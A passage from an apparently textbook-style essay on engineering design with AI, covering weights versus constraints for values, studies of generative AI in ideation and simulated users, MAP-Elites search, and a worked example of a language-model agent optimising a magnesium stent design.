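After expressing a value as a number, the engineer must decide how to give it to the AI. For example, Design A of a cordless drill weighs 2.0 kg, and 95% of users can operate it. Design B weighs 1.6 kg, but only 80% of users can operate it because its trigger is stiff.

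The engineer could put access into the objective with a weight w, and have the AI minimise

mass + w × excluded share.

The excluded share is 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B. At w = 1, A scores 2.05 and B scores 1.80, so the AI picks B. The two scores are equal when 2.0 + 0.05w = 1.6 + 0.20w, which gives w = 0.4/0.15, or about 2.67. The AI picks A only when w is above this value.

A weight of 1 means that shutting out one more user in every hundred is acceptable if it saves more than 10 grams, so it isn't as neutral as it may look. To get A, the engineer has to value each percentage point of access at more than about 27 grams. Few people could say offhand whether 10 or 27 grams is right. The effect of a weight also depends on the units. If someone switches mass to grams in the objective and leaves w at 1, access barely affects the decision.

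Alternatively, the engineer could require that at least 90% of users can operate the drill. B fails this requirement, so the AI picks A, and nobody has to decide how many grams a gain in access is worth. A constraint suits a value that people regard as an obligation, because no saving in mass can make up for violating it. It is also easier to explain to the people affected, who can understand "at least nine in ten" and object to it.

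The remaining option is to leave the choice to people. A design is Pareto-optimal if no other available design is at least as good on every count and better on one. A and B both qualify, since B is lighter and A is easier to use. The AI finds the Pareto-optimal designs, and people pick among them. This can rescue designs that no weight would ever select. Suppose design C weighs 1.85 kg and 86% of users can operate it:

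| Design | Mass | Can operate it | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 kg | 95% | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| B | 1.6 kg | 80% | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| C | 1.85 kg | 86% | 1.99 | 2.27 |

C is lighter than A and easier to use than B, so it is Pareto-optimal. But it scores better than B only when w is above 4.17 and better than A only when w is below 1.67, so it never ranks first. A buyer who saw all three might still prefer C.

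Human choice also has limits. People can compare designs on a curve when there are two objectives, but with six, almost every design is best at something and the list becomes too long to compare. People also can't choose among designs thousands of times a night while an agent searches, so the agent needs some weights or constraints in the meantime.

Constraints are the worse choice in several situations. A constraint gives no credit for doing better than the limit. If the search finds a drill that weighs 1.99 kg and that exactly 90% of users can operate, it will rank that drill above A, giving up five percentage points of access to save 10 grams. Several strict limits together may rule out every design, and then somebody has to decide which limit to relax. A hard limit also treats an uncertain measurement as exact. If 40 people test the drill, 36 successes pass the 90% limit and 35 fail it,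 so one person's result can eliminate a design. For values such as lower carbon emissions, where less is always better and any particular limit would be arbitrary, a weight is usually more sensible.

The engineer can combine the methods by using a constraint for the minimum that people are owed and a weight for improvements above it. With the 90% limit and w = 1, the 1.99 kg drill scores 2.09 and A scores 2.05, so A is again the better design. If two or three designs still have similar scores, the users can choose between them.

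None of these methods helps if the measure misses the problem. Suppose 20 of every 100 users have arthritis, and the five people who can't operate A are all among them. A passes the 90% limit overall, but only 75% of users with arthritis can use it. If the value behind the requirement is fairness, the limit should apply to each group separately. An optimiser will also exploit loopholes in a requirement's wording, so a requirement that was good enough for a human designer may need rewriting for an AI.

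### What AI adds to the list

*MaterialVellum* (2026) cites earlier work showing that both novices and professionals need better support in stating constraints and respecting them. The paper presents a way of giving constraints to AI through materials and gestures.

Generative AI can at least help designers identify more constraints. Aruon, Shealy and Gero (2025), in *An Empirical Study Measuring the Effects of Generative AI*, asked 60 undergraduate engineering students to design a sustainable redevelopment of a site on their campus. One group used generative AI to identify the design constraints and the other did not. Both groups then developed concepts without AI. The AI group identified significantly more constraints and produced more concepts related to environmental sustainability. Brain imaging indicated less mental effort in the AI group during both stages, particularly in a region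 associated with abstract thinking.

The carry-over suggests that the students took something from the list into their own designing. But the result is a count of constraints and concepts, and a longer list is not necessarily better. An AI can easily produce twenty plausible constraints for a campus site, of which only five matter, and miss the footpath that everyone uses. Aruon and colleagues treat the reduced effort as efficiency, but it could also mean that the students thought less about the problem. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Overcoming Present Bias in Engineering Design and Construction with Future Thinking* (2025), reports similar benefits among 90 civil engineering students, including more climate-related risks identified with AI. Because the task is so similar and Aruon and Shealy are also at Virginia Tech, the two samples may overlap, so it is safer not to count the dissertation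 as independent confirmation.

The next step, making a value concrete, looks harder. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 interaction designers to pick one of ten values and spend 20 minutes using AI tools to sketch a new AI product that served it. Sixteen struggled to turn the value into concrete ideas. One wanted to support creativity but kept "relying on abstract words that were hard to turn into actual design features". Repeatedly explaining the value to the AI did help some of them work out what they meant.

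In 13 of the 18 sessions, designers accepted AI suggestions too early, often because the suggestions sounded technically competent and repeated the value the designers had chosen. In one resulting sketch, a tool meant to promote sustainability would probably need constant data collection and retraining, but the sketch did not address the energy this would use. In another, a tool meant to support autonomy automatically checked designers' work against company standards, with no visible way to override it.

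The designers chose efficiency more often than any other value. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI tools that the designers routinely use, which support efficiency more readily than other values. That may be right, but the participants chose their value before they used any AI in the session, and people who work to deadlines might choose efficiency anyway. The study also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether designers would accept a confident colleague's suggestions just as quickly. All 18 participants were designing AI products rather than physical products such as brackets or drills.

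### Asking simulated users

If an AI can list constraints, it might also simulate the people designers would otherwise have to ask. A firm could have a language model answer as 500 different drill users within hours. *iReDev* (2025) describes Elicitron, a system that creates varied simulated users, puts them through scenarios with a product and then interviews them. Elicitron found latent needs, which people have but don't think to mention, and did better than a traditional kind of interview with lead users.

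Finding a possible need is a modest task because the firm can check it with real people afterwards. Estimating how many people have the need, or which people, is much harder. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on two large surveys, one of attitudes in the United States and one of values in 63 countries. Each model received a person's demographic details and was asked to answer as that person. The baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same details.

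No model beat the best baseline at predicting individuals. The models at best tied with the lookup table on the American survey and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline on the international one. They reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, which is probably why simulated users can look convincing, but they greatly overstated the effect of group identity. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% in the simulated answers. When Chen and colleagues used the answers to decide which group a product team should target, the models pointed to the wrong group in 50 to 72% of cases, and the larger models were no safer to use than the small one.

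Newer models and richer descriptions have changed the problem but not removed it. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, and gave them eight of each person's earlier answers as well as demographic details. This time the models made groups look more alike than they are. They kept differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or even reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups.

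Chen and colleagues found exaggerated differences and Wang and colleagues found muted ones, probably in part because the models had different information about each person. This inconsistency is worse for a firm than a constant bias, because the firm can't correct the answers by always shrinking or always widening the gaps. The models also have difficulty with people who belong to several groups at once. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) reports that they can handle one or two dimensions of identity. A designer of bathroom rails needs to hear from a left-handed woman of 80 with arthritis and poor eyesight, but a model may represent only her age.

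All of these studies concern opinions, but whether someone can pull a stiff trigger depends on her hand, and a model that simulates her answers is based only on text about hands. The 95% and 80% figures in the drill example therefore have to come from people who have held the drill, or from measurements of grip strength in the population.

Simulated users can still help rehearse a study. *UXAgent* (2025), which simulates website tests, is intended for pilot sessions before a study with real people. Its makers note that agents tend to take the shortest path to a purchase, unlike human shoppers, who wander. A firm that wants to use simulated users for more than rehearsal can test them on questions its real customers have already answered, and compare the results with those from a simple lookup table. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) likewise recommends validating simulated respondents against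 real population data before using them to inform decisions.

Making the simulation more detailed also reduces privacy. In the survey sample that Wang and colleagues used, four demographic fields singled out 0.1% of respondents and eight earlier answers singled out 18%, but together they singled out 90%. A care home that gives a model its residents' records to avoid bothering them therefore exposes them to being identified.

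Even a perfect simulation would serve only the outcome values, because the residents would have no part in the decision and no chance to change their minds after hearing one another.

### When values conflict, resist measurement or change

One objection to this procedure is that values conflict in ways no formula can settle. Suppose designs P, Q and R rank in that order on safety, but Q, R, P on access and R, P, Q on environmental impact. P beats Q on two of the three values, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so majority rule can't pick a winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, every method of combining voters' rankings violates at least one modest condition, such as that no single voter should dictate the result. The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that the theorem applies equally to design criteria.

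However, the theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone. It doesn't apply to a weighted objective, which uses amounts and a rate of exchange between them, though designers must then defend the rate. Nor does it apply to constraints, which sort designs into acceptable and unacceptable without ranking them all. It is often better to change the options. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt estuary, which would have destroyed its tidal ecology. It eventually built a barrier that stays open and closes only when a flood threatens. Airport body scanners seemed to force a choice between security and privacy until, as Spiekermann recounts, one maker showed passengers as stick figures.

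Designers can also change how they specify a value. When refrigerator makers had to replace coolants that damage the ozone layer, they first took safety to mean a coolant that does not burn, which ruled out some of the best options for the climate. Later they took it to mean a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator, which made flammable coolants acceptable. Such a change is legitimate only if the new requirement protects people as well as the old one did.

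Conflicts between people need different treatment from conflicts between values. Van de Poel warns that negotiation may just reflect who has power, and a care home's manager has more power than a resident with dementia. But people can agree on a requirement for different reasons. The resident may want a rail she can use alone because she values her privacy, while the manager may want it to save money on nursing.

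A second objection is that some values, such as dignity, can't be measured directly, and whatever the engineer measures instead will leave part of the value out. The scanner with stick figures protected privacy, but passengers still had to raise their hands like suspects, and a competitor gained from a version that let them keep their hands down. Engineers can respond by writing requirements about what must not happen. The designers whom Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues observed could often tell that a suggestion was wrong before they could say what would be right, and "no resident has to call a nurse in order to stand up" is easier to check than "the rail respects dignity". Engineers can also leave the value out of the formula and have residents judge the prototypes. Both approaches reduce the problem, but van de Poel concedes that there are currently no good methods for confirming that a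 finished design embeds the intended values.

The third objection is that values change after a product is released, so a design may serve outdated values. Van de Poel lists five ways this happens: a new value can emerge, an old one can become relevant to a product, its importance can shift, people can come to understand it differently, or the requirements that serve it can change along with the technology. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made people feel watched even when it was not recording, so designers had to consider privacy of space as well as privacy of data. Even when a value stays the same, the way people use a product can defeat it, as when an efficient appliance is so cheap to run that people use it more and save no energy.

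Designers can respond by monitoring the product and being ready to redesign it, and the record of translations helps them do this. If the care home later admits more residents with arthritis, the engineer can trace the 30 to 40 mm grip back up the hierarchy, find that it was based on a trial with people who could close their hands, and revise only what depends on that assumption. An agent can then redo the geometry quickly. A software update can reach every user, but improving the next model of a drill doesn't fix the stiff triggers on those already sold, so long-lived hardware needs wider margins or replaceable parts from the start.

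## Generating ideas with AI without narrowing the range

The next step after writing down the care home's requirements is to think of designs that might meet them. Variety matters more than quantity at this stage, and AI can increase or reduce it. An agent can list fifty concepts for a grab rail in about a minute, but if all fifty screw to the wall, the list won't help an engineer who has just found that the wall is plasterboard.

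### Fixation on an early idea

Design fixation means staying close to an example or first idea and so missing better alternatives. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes three habits that cause it in people: seeing an object only in its usual use, sticking to a familiar strategy, and choosing whatever takes the least effort. The bias is unconscious, so an engineer who has thought only of wall-mounted rails may believe there were no other options.

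Chen and colleagues argue that generative models have a fixation of their own, caused mainly by unbalanced training data and the way the models work. If most office chairs in the training pictures have five castors, the model will tend to draw five castors. A vague prompt makes this worse. In their study, ten novice designers produced 96 office-chair designs with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models limit how novel and varied the results are.

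Designers can then repeat the model's patterns in their own work. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, in which people sketched ideas using Midjourney, Google Image Search or no aid. The Midjourney group's designs were less varied and less original than the other groups', and people often copied elements of the AI's pictures. According to *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), the same experiment suggests that fixation can shift from the initial example to the AI's material.

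*Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* also warns that in participatory design, once a finished-looking proposal is on the screen, people respond to it and stop exploring the open problem. Suppose a resident asks for "something to hold", the agent draws a chrome rail, and the resident says it looks nice. The team may record a preference for chrome that the resident never had.

### One person's ideas and the whole group's

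AI can give each member of a team more ideas while reducing the number of different ideas the team has overall. Suppose five engineers each think of four concepts, one that they all share and three that nobody else has. The team has 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 different concepts. If each engineer then asks the same model for help and ends up with eight concepts, seven shared by all and one unique, the team has 7 + 5 × 1 = 12. Each engineer has twice as many concepts and feels more creative, and nobody can see the loss without comparing lists.

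These numbers are invented, but researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern, mostly in writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites the best-known experiment, by Doshi and Hauser in 2024, in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but also more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that human-written essays added about two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as GPT-4 essays did. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that AI improved individual work and reduced effort, but the collection as a whole became less diverse as more people adopted AI.

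It is less clear how much this loss of variety matters in engineering. If five engineers pick the same screw because it is the right one, their agreement is good, and a varied set of concepts can include many bad ones. The loss matters mainly at the concept stage, before anyone knows which approach will work. Measures of diversity also tend to compare the wording of ideas. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) acknowledges that such measures can miss differences a human reader would notice. For example, "a rail fixed to the wall" and "a rail fixed to the floor" have nearly the same wording, but only the second would work in a room with plasterboard walls.

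The way people use the model also affects how varied their ideas are. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied when an AI asked them questions about those ideas. An AI that made suggestions narrowed the range when the task was to find new uses for everyday objects, but kept it wide when the task was to invent products. An engineer could therefore tell an agent to ask questions, such as what happens if the wall is weak, before showing its own drawings.

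### What AI did to designers' ideas

The clearest evidence that novelty and usefulness can come apart is from graphic design. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, asked 36 people with some graphic design experience to make social media adverts for a research group. Each person worked for 25 minutes with ChatGPT and its image generator and for 25 minutes without AI, in random order. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, rated all 105 eligible designs, and 155 online volunteers rated ten each. None of the raters knew which designs had involved AI. The table gives the estimated effect of AI on each rating:

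| Rating | Clients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Weird | +1.30 | +0.66 |
| Visually appealing | +0.26, could be chance | +0.45 |
| Useful | +0.02, could be chance | 0.00, could be chance |
| Represents the client well | −0.19, could be chance | Not asked |

The estimates for usefulness are precise enough that a gain as large as the one for creativity is very unlikely. Clients liked the colours of the AI-supported designs but called several of the adverts "too busy" and complained that they couldn't read the text. Among the participants, 17 chose an AI-supported design as their best and 19 chose one they had made without AI. However, usefulness was judged by guessing whether people would click on the advert, and Fu and colleagues did not run the adverts to check.

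In *How Generative AI Supports Human in Conceptual Design*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) had 20 novices design a baby chair and a set of musical bricks, with 20 minutes for each. Five used ChatGPT, five used Midjourney, five used both and five worked without AI. Of the 15 who used AI, 13 said it helped them generate ideas and 11 said it helped them define the problem. Thirteen also said that people led the selection and evaluation of ideas. Some of those working without AI skipped that stage and developed their first idea, whereas having many AI proposals gave people something to criticise.

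Five professional designers then rated the results from 1 to 7. Average novelty was 3.20 without AI, 3.98 with ChatGPT, 4.60 with Midjourney and 4.90 with both. Differences in feasibility and usability were small enough to be due to chance. The overall scores also favoured AI, at 4.10 to 4.34 against 3.59, but they are misleading because they are plain averages of five ratings that include cost, where a higher rating means a more expensive product. With the cost rating reversed, all three AI groups average about 4.03 and the group without AI averages 3.78, so roughly two-thirds of the advantage disappears. Each group had only five people, and the study took place in 2023 with GPT-3.5, which is long outdated.

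In *Comparing TRIZ and brainstorming in human–agent design collaboration*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two idea-generation techniques with 32 people from a design school, all with more than five years of product design experience. Half worked with AI agents and half with a human designer. Their tasks were to help tourists who don't speak the local language and beginners who can't cook. These were product and service design tasks that didn't involve calculating loads or stresses.

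Each participant used both techniques, for eight minutes each. In brainstorming, which is unstructured, people produce as many ideas as they can and postpone judgement. TRIZ is highly structured. The designer states the problem as a contradiction, looks it up in a table, and applies one or more of 40 inventive principles drawn from patents. For example, the contradiction could be that a rail should stick out far enough to grip but not get in the nurse's way. One principle is to make a fixed part movable, which suggests a rail that folds up.

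People scored 3.84 for the number of solutions when working with AI and 1.94 when working with a human partner, so they produced about twice as many with AI in the same time. They also looked at the problem from more angles with AI. Brainstorming produced more solutions than TRIZ (3.44 against 2.34), but TRIZ solutions were more detailed. Originality was highest (3.56) when two people brainstormed together and lowest (1.20) when two people used TRIZ.

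Ge and colleagues conclude that genuine creative breakthroughs still require human intuition and experience. That goes well beyond their data. Pairs of people had both the best and the worst originality scores, and averaged over both techniques, they were not reliably more original than people working with AI. The human partner was also the same senior designer every time, so a different partner might have changed the result.

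Structure may help when it steers people away from obvious ideas. *Analogical reasoning with large language models* (Kokate and Onkar, 2026) tested a tool that gives designers AI-generated analogies from distant fields. In an experiment with 24 undergraduate design students, experts rated ideas from the groups using the tool as significantly more novel. For the rail, an analogy with a tent pole, which wedges itself in place, might have led to the floor-to-ceiling pole.

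### A search that keeps different designs

Optimisation causes its own kind of narrowing. The search for the lightest bracket arm went straight to a thin blade and would have discarded everything else along the way. Quality-diversity search is a form of evolutionary search that returns many designs, each good of its kind. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, works like this:

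1. A person chooses a score, such as low mass, and one or more characteristics in which the designs should differ, such as width.
2. The program divides the range of each characteristic into bins.
3. It creates some random designs, simulates each one, and works out its score and its bin.
4. It stores a design if the bin is empty or if the design beats the one already there, and otherwise discards it.
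5. It makes new designs by mixing or changing existing ones, tests them in the same way, and continues until the time runs out.

Take the steel arm again, with three bins for its width. All five candidates below meet the stress limit:

| Width × depth | Mass | Bin | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 12 mm | 301 g | 20 mm or more | Stores it |
| 2.5 × 48 mm | 75 g | Under 5 mm | Stores it |
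| 10 × 24 mm | 151 g | 5 to 20 mm | Stores it |
| 30 × 14 mm | 264 g | 20 mm or more | Replaces the 301 g arm |
| 10 × 30 mm | 188 g | 5 to 20 mm | Discards it, because the 151 g arm is lighter |

MAP-Elites keeps the 151 g and 264 g arms as well as the 75 g blade, because it compares each arm only with others of similar width. The engineer can then choose an arm with a safe edge, even though nobody wrote a constraint about edges.

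The designs still vary only within the geometry parametrisation, so this search will never produce a pole. More characteristics also require more simulations. With 12 bins for each, two characteristics give 144 combinations and three give 1,728. At an hour per simulation, testing just one design for each of the 1,728 would take 72 days on one computer.

*From Metrics to Meaning*, a study by Walton, Evans and colleagues at Swansea University, tested whether such a collection helps people. Its online program let anyone design a simple two-dimensional car to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. This is the closest of these experiments to engineering because a physics simulation scores the designs, although the AI is an evolutionary algorithm, not a generative model. While the algorithm searched, users could edit cars, feed designs back to it and open four galleries of earlier cars. MAP-Elites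 filled three, sorting the cars by wheel speed, wheel size or body shape. The fourth was a random sample of every car tested so far, good or bad.

The program recorded 808 sessions. In half of them, the user only watched. In the others, users who opened a gallery stayed 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 9.4 minutes for those who didn't. They also improved on the best starting car by 373%, compared with 197%. Swansea University's press release *Can AI make us more creative?* (2025) says that people who were shown the suggestions produced better designs.

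But users chose whether to open the galleries, and people who open every menu are probably keener. The algorithm also keeps improving the cars for as long as the program runs, so longer sessions should produce better cars regardless of gallery use. When 12 engineering students did the task in a laboratory with a fixed number of rounds, Walton and colleagues found no significant link between gallery use and improvement, although 12 people are too few to rule one out.

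The comparison between varied and random galleries was inconclusive. Online, users picked more designs from each MAP-Elites gallery than from the random one. In the laboratory, four students preferred the MAP-Elites gallery, five the random one, and three had mixed opinions. One student deliberately picked poor cars to explore new ideas, which suggests that bad examples can be useful. *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (2024), an earlier account of the same data, reported that there was no convincing evidence that the MAP-Elites suggestions helped the design process more than random ones, and that a mixture seemed beneficial.

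### Choices for a design team

The fixation experiment and research on group problem-solving both favour having team members think of their own concepts before they see the AI's. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* draws on the group research to argue that groups need to protect independently generated solutions from early agreement, for instance by limiting contact between subgroups. *Partnering with Generative AI* cites earlier work in which the timing of AI help mattered, but none of the design experiments above varied the order. Starting alone has a risk, because an engineer who has already sketched a wall rail may ask the agent only for better wall rails. It would be safer to give the agent the brief without the sketch and compare its concepts with the engineer's afterwards. This takes perhaps twenty minutes, so it seems worth doing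 even though the evidence is limited.

Using several models is a less certain remedy. The novices who had both ChatGPT and Midjourney scored highest for novelty, but Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the combination. One participant mostly copied text from one program into the other. None of these experiments tried the different approach of giving the same brief to two rival language models. *FocusGen* (2026) cites evidence that the similarity between users' ideas occurs with several language models, so switching models may not help. A team can easily check this by giving one brief to three models and counting the concepts that only one of them produced.

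Varying the instructions to a single model may work as well. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) recommends asking the model to answer as a particular person, such as a software engineer who collects stamps, but notes that some personas work better than others. Language models are poor at predicting what real groups of people think, but that matters less here because a persona only has to prompt an idea that the team can then test.

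The team must also choose between a ranked list and a spread of different designs. A ranked list suits a late stage, when the score captures nearly everything that matters. Early on, its top ten entries may be versions of the same design. The Swansea experiments didn't test this choice, because they compared a varied gallery with a random one, not with a list of the highest scorers. Research without AI offers some support for a spread. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who made three advert prototypes before getting any feedback ended up with better adverts, judged partly by real clicks, than people who got feedback after every prototype.

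Finally, someone has to choose among the ideas, and AI makes this harder by producing more of them, as *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) notes about engineering design. The novices said that people led this stage, but their account doesn't show that people chose well. None of these experiments compared selection by people with selection by AI, and in the wider research, people working with AI did worst on tasks that involved choosing. A visible score can also dominate the decision. Seven of the 12 Swansea students said they focused on the number. For the bathroom, the engineer could calculate which concepts can't hold the load, remove them, group the rest by how they work, and keep the best of each group. The residents would then choose between a rail, a pole and a different bath rather than three rails.

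## Letting an AI agent refine a design: a stent as worked example

Once the care home's residents have chosen a rail, somebody has to set every width, radius and thickness of its bracket. A formula was enough for a flat steel bar, but most real parts need a simulation for every attempt. If each simulation takes hours, an engineer has time for only a few dozen. In November 2026, Starostina and colleagues, mostly at the German research centre Helmholtz-Zentrum Hereon, published a stent study that describes in detail how an agent did this work. The agent was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

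### The part, the objective and the limits

A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. To make this one, a laser cuts a magnesium tube 16 mm across into five linked rings of zigzag struts. A doctor squeezes the stent onto a balloon, moves it to the narrowed section and inflates the balloon until the stent is about 23 mm wide. When the balloon deflates, the stent springs back a little. The metal deforms most in the 60 bends of the zigzag, called crowns. Magnesium is useful because it dissolves in the body over time, but it stretches less before breaking than the metals in permanent stents.

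The simulation calculates the plastic strain, or permanent deformation, of each of the stent's roughly 37,000 elements. A crown's strain is the average of its five most strained elements. The objective is the 90th percentile of the 60 crown strains, a value that only the six worst crowns exceed. For the original stent it was 0.1604, or about 16%. Starostina and colleagues avoided using the single highest strain because it depends heavily on how the software divides the part into elements and on where the simulation holds the stent in place.

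A stent that opened less would also be strained less, so a new design had to stay within limits based on the original:

| Measure | Original | Limit | Agent's best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (crown strain) | 0.1604 | As low as possible | 0.1085 |
| Inner diameter after springing back | 21.259 mm | At least 21.249 mm | 21.252 mm |
| Shortening | 1.331 mm | At most 1.361 mm | 1.202 mm |
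| Metal volume | 229.2 mm³ | At most 229.2 mm³ | 228.5 mm³ |
| Length as cut | 38.7 mm | At most 41 mm | 39.1 mm |

Further rules kept every design buildable, for example by requiring each crown to be at least 0.57 mm wide.

The agent changed the stent by writing short text files that set its geometry parameters. The numbers of rings, crowns and links are fixed. Each crown has its own width, tip width and position, plus up to six smooth bumps on its edges. Four values specify which edge each bump is on, where it sits, how far it reaches and how much metal it adds or removes. That makes 27 values per crown and 1,620 for all 60. The links and a few settings shared by the whole stent bring the total to about 1,650. An ordinary parameter study would vary four of the shared settings.

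The agent first worked on the stent in pilot sessions, while the researchers were still building the system and adding to the list of values. The final run started with the complete list and no record of the pilot sessions.

### One round of the loop

The agent had 15 simulations of about two hours each, including the one of the original stent, and could submit up to three designs per round.

In the first round of the final run, the agent began by reading the results for the original design, which included a table of the strain in every crown, named by its ring and its angle around the tube. The design files use the same names, so the agent could match a high strain in the table to the entry that can change it. It could also analyse the full simulation data with its own code. It ran five short programs and looked at one plot before submitting anything.

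It then wrote three design files, each based on a different idea, and used the free check. The check builds the CAD model, applies the rules and reports the metal volume without using up a simulation. With each design, the agent had to submit its reasons and its predictions. Ordinary programs then built, simulated and scored the designs, and returned the results next to the predictions:

| Idea | Predicted objective | Simulated objective | Limit broken |
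|---|---|---|---|
| Straight legs half as long again, with thinner struts | 0.146 | 0.136 | Inner diameter |
| Wider crown tips, with shorter legs | 0.148 | 0.167 | Shortening |
| Bumps that add metal at the crown tips and remove it from the shoulders, with changed links | 0.141 | 0.121 | Shortening |

The wider tips with shorter legs made the stent worse, although the agent had predicted an improvement. The bumps worked much better than predicted, but the stent shortened by 1.44 mm, which was too much. In the following rounds, the agent kept the bumps and lengthened the legs, first by 13% and then by 21%. Longer legs had reduced strain and shortening in the first round, but had also made the inner diameter somewhat smaller.

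Starostina and colleagues report that three quarters of the total gain came from this first round. That is true only under a looser shortening limit of 1.53 mm, which they use to compare methods because rebuilding and remeshing alone can noticeably change a design's shortening. All three designs failed under the stricter limit the agent was given. The best design of the run also meets the strict limits.

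### What the agent achieved, and what Tosca did

The best design lowered the objective by 32%. The run took six rounds and 35 hours, and the language model calls cost US$19.44. Of that, US$1.81 paid for the text the model wrote, and the rest paid for it to reread the conversation, which grew with every round.

The agent improved the score by 0.052, far more than the noise. When the researchers rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, which should make almost no difference, the scores changed by at most 0.003. Excluding the six crowns that the simulation's supports load artificially, the most strained crown and the most strained element also improved by 32%, so the agent had not lowered the percentile by making the worst crowns worse. Its predictions also became more accurate. Their errors were 0.010–0.020 in the first round and no more than 0.0035 from the fourth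 round on.

The search was simpler than the figure of 1,650 values suggests. The agent set about 800 values in its third design and about 1,200 from its tenth onward, but mostly by copying two or three crown shapes around the stent. Such a design can be described with 27 to 40 values. A classical optimiser might do well with that shorter list, but nobody has tried it on the stent. Starostina and colleagues reply that finding the shorter list was part of the agent's work, which is fair, since an engineer normally has to do it.

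They compared the agent with Tosca, a commercial program that improves a shape by moving points on its surface a little after each simulation. Given the same starting design and 15 simulations, Tosca lowered the objective by 10% at its third simulation and never did better. *Efficient Optimization Based on FEA and CFD Simulations*, a product page from Tosca's maker, Dassault Systèmes, says that existing designs often need only small changes, but this stent seems to have needed larger ones.

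Tosca was minimising a different quantity, the highest stress on the surfaces it could move. That stress fell to 39% below its starting value, while strain built up in small regions next to the links and supports that Tosca could not change, and the real objective went back up. The agent's instructions included the real objective and limits. The researchers also tried two Tosca set-ups closer to the real objective, but neither produced a design that beat the original in the simulations they ran. They think an expert might well be able to optimise this stent in Tosca with a different set-up.

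Tosca did much better when it started from a better design. In a pilot session, GPT-6 Astra had proposed a simple fix in a single reply, which was to keep the struts at a uniform width instead of narrowing them at the crown tips. From that design, Tosca lowered the objective by a further 14%, to 20% below the original. This suggests dividing the work so that an agent changes the proportions and a shape optimiser then refines the surface.

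### A fuller simulation of an earlier design

The two-hour simulation covers only the stent's expansion. It leaves out the earlier step of squeezing the stent onto the balloon, which bends the crowns the opposite way and can damage them. Dirk Steglich and Jacques Besson had built a fuller model of the same stent that covers the whole sequence and tracks the tiny pores that form as metal fails. Steglich used this model, which the agent had no access to, to simulate the original design in 17 hours and one of the agent's pilot designs in 39 hours.

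The pilot design was 25% better than the original in the simple simulation and 14% better on the same measure in the fuller one, which nobody had optimised for. In the fuller simulation, its most damaged spot began to fail when the stent was 16.1 mm wide, compared with 15.2 mm for the original, and had 63% less damage at full expansion.

The fuller model also revealed some drawbacks. Squeezing the new design onto the balloon took about 16% more force, and neighbouring crown tips touched when it was fully squeezed. The new design also spread the strain over more metal, so 8.6% of the stent passed the point where pores start to merge, up from 7.0%. The design limits covered none of these problems, and the simple simulation couldn't have shown the squeezing problems. Both designs began to fail well before reaching their full width, though the test used the magnesium alloy that accumulates damage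 fastest. The best design, with the 32% gain, has not gone through the fuller model.

### Whether the agent used the simulation results

An agent could improve a stent by applying what it already knows about stents, without really using the results, and some of the improvement did come from prior knowledge. The single-reply fix lowered the objective by 7.5%. GPT-6 Astra proposed the same kind of change, about half as large, even when the researchers left out the table of crown strains. When they instead kept the numbers but replaced every physical description with neutral names, the model moved a link to avoid a high strain that existed only because of how the simulation holds the stent. The move gained nothing and made the stent shorten by 66% more.

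To find out what the results contributed, Starostina and colleagues replayed the final run up to a certain round and let the agent continue from there four times. In two of these continuations it received the real results, and in the other two it received the same numbers shuffled between crowns of the same kind, so they looked plausible but were matched to the wrong crowns.

When they did this after the first round, the agent was clearly using the table it was given. In each continuation, it wrote three new designs and named the three crowns it expected to be most strained in each. With shuffled results, 14 of its 18 choices were among the five worst crowns in the false table, and only one was among the five that were actually worst. With real results, 12 of the 18 were among the actual worst five.

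The agent used the table to make predictions but may not have used it for design, so the researchers repeated the test at the point just before the best design, when the agent had been correcting single crowns. With real results, the agent aimed its changes at the most strained crowns in both continuations, once by widening crowns according to their strain and once by lengthening three of the worst five. With shuffled results, it did so in neither. Its main reinforcement then was to change settings shared by the whole stent, rather than the crowns falsely marked as most strained, and the test doesn't show why.

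The control therefore shows that the agent used results for individual crowns, at least late in the run. It was too limited to show how much of the 32% depended on them, because there were only two continuations of each kind at each point and nobody simulated the resulting designs.

### Two smaller problems where other optimisers compete

The stent design has far more values than an optimiser could explore in 15 simulations. Two easier problems show how much of the agent's lead depends on this difficulty.

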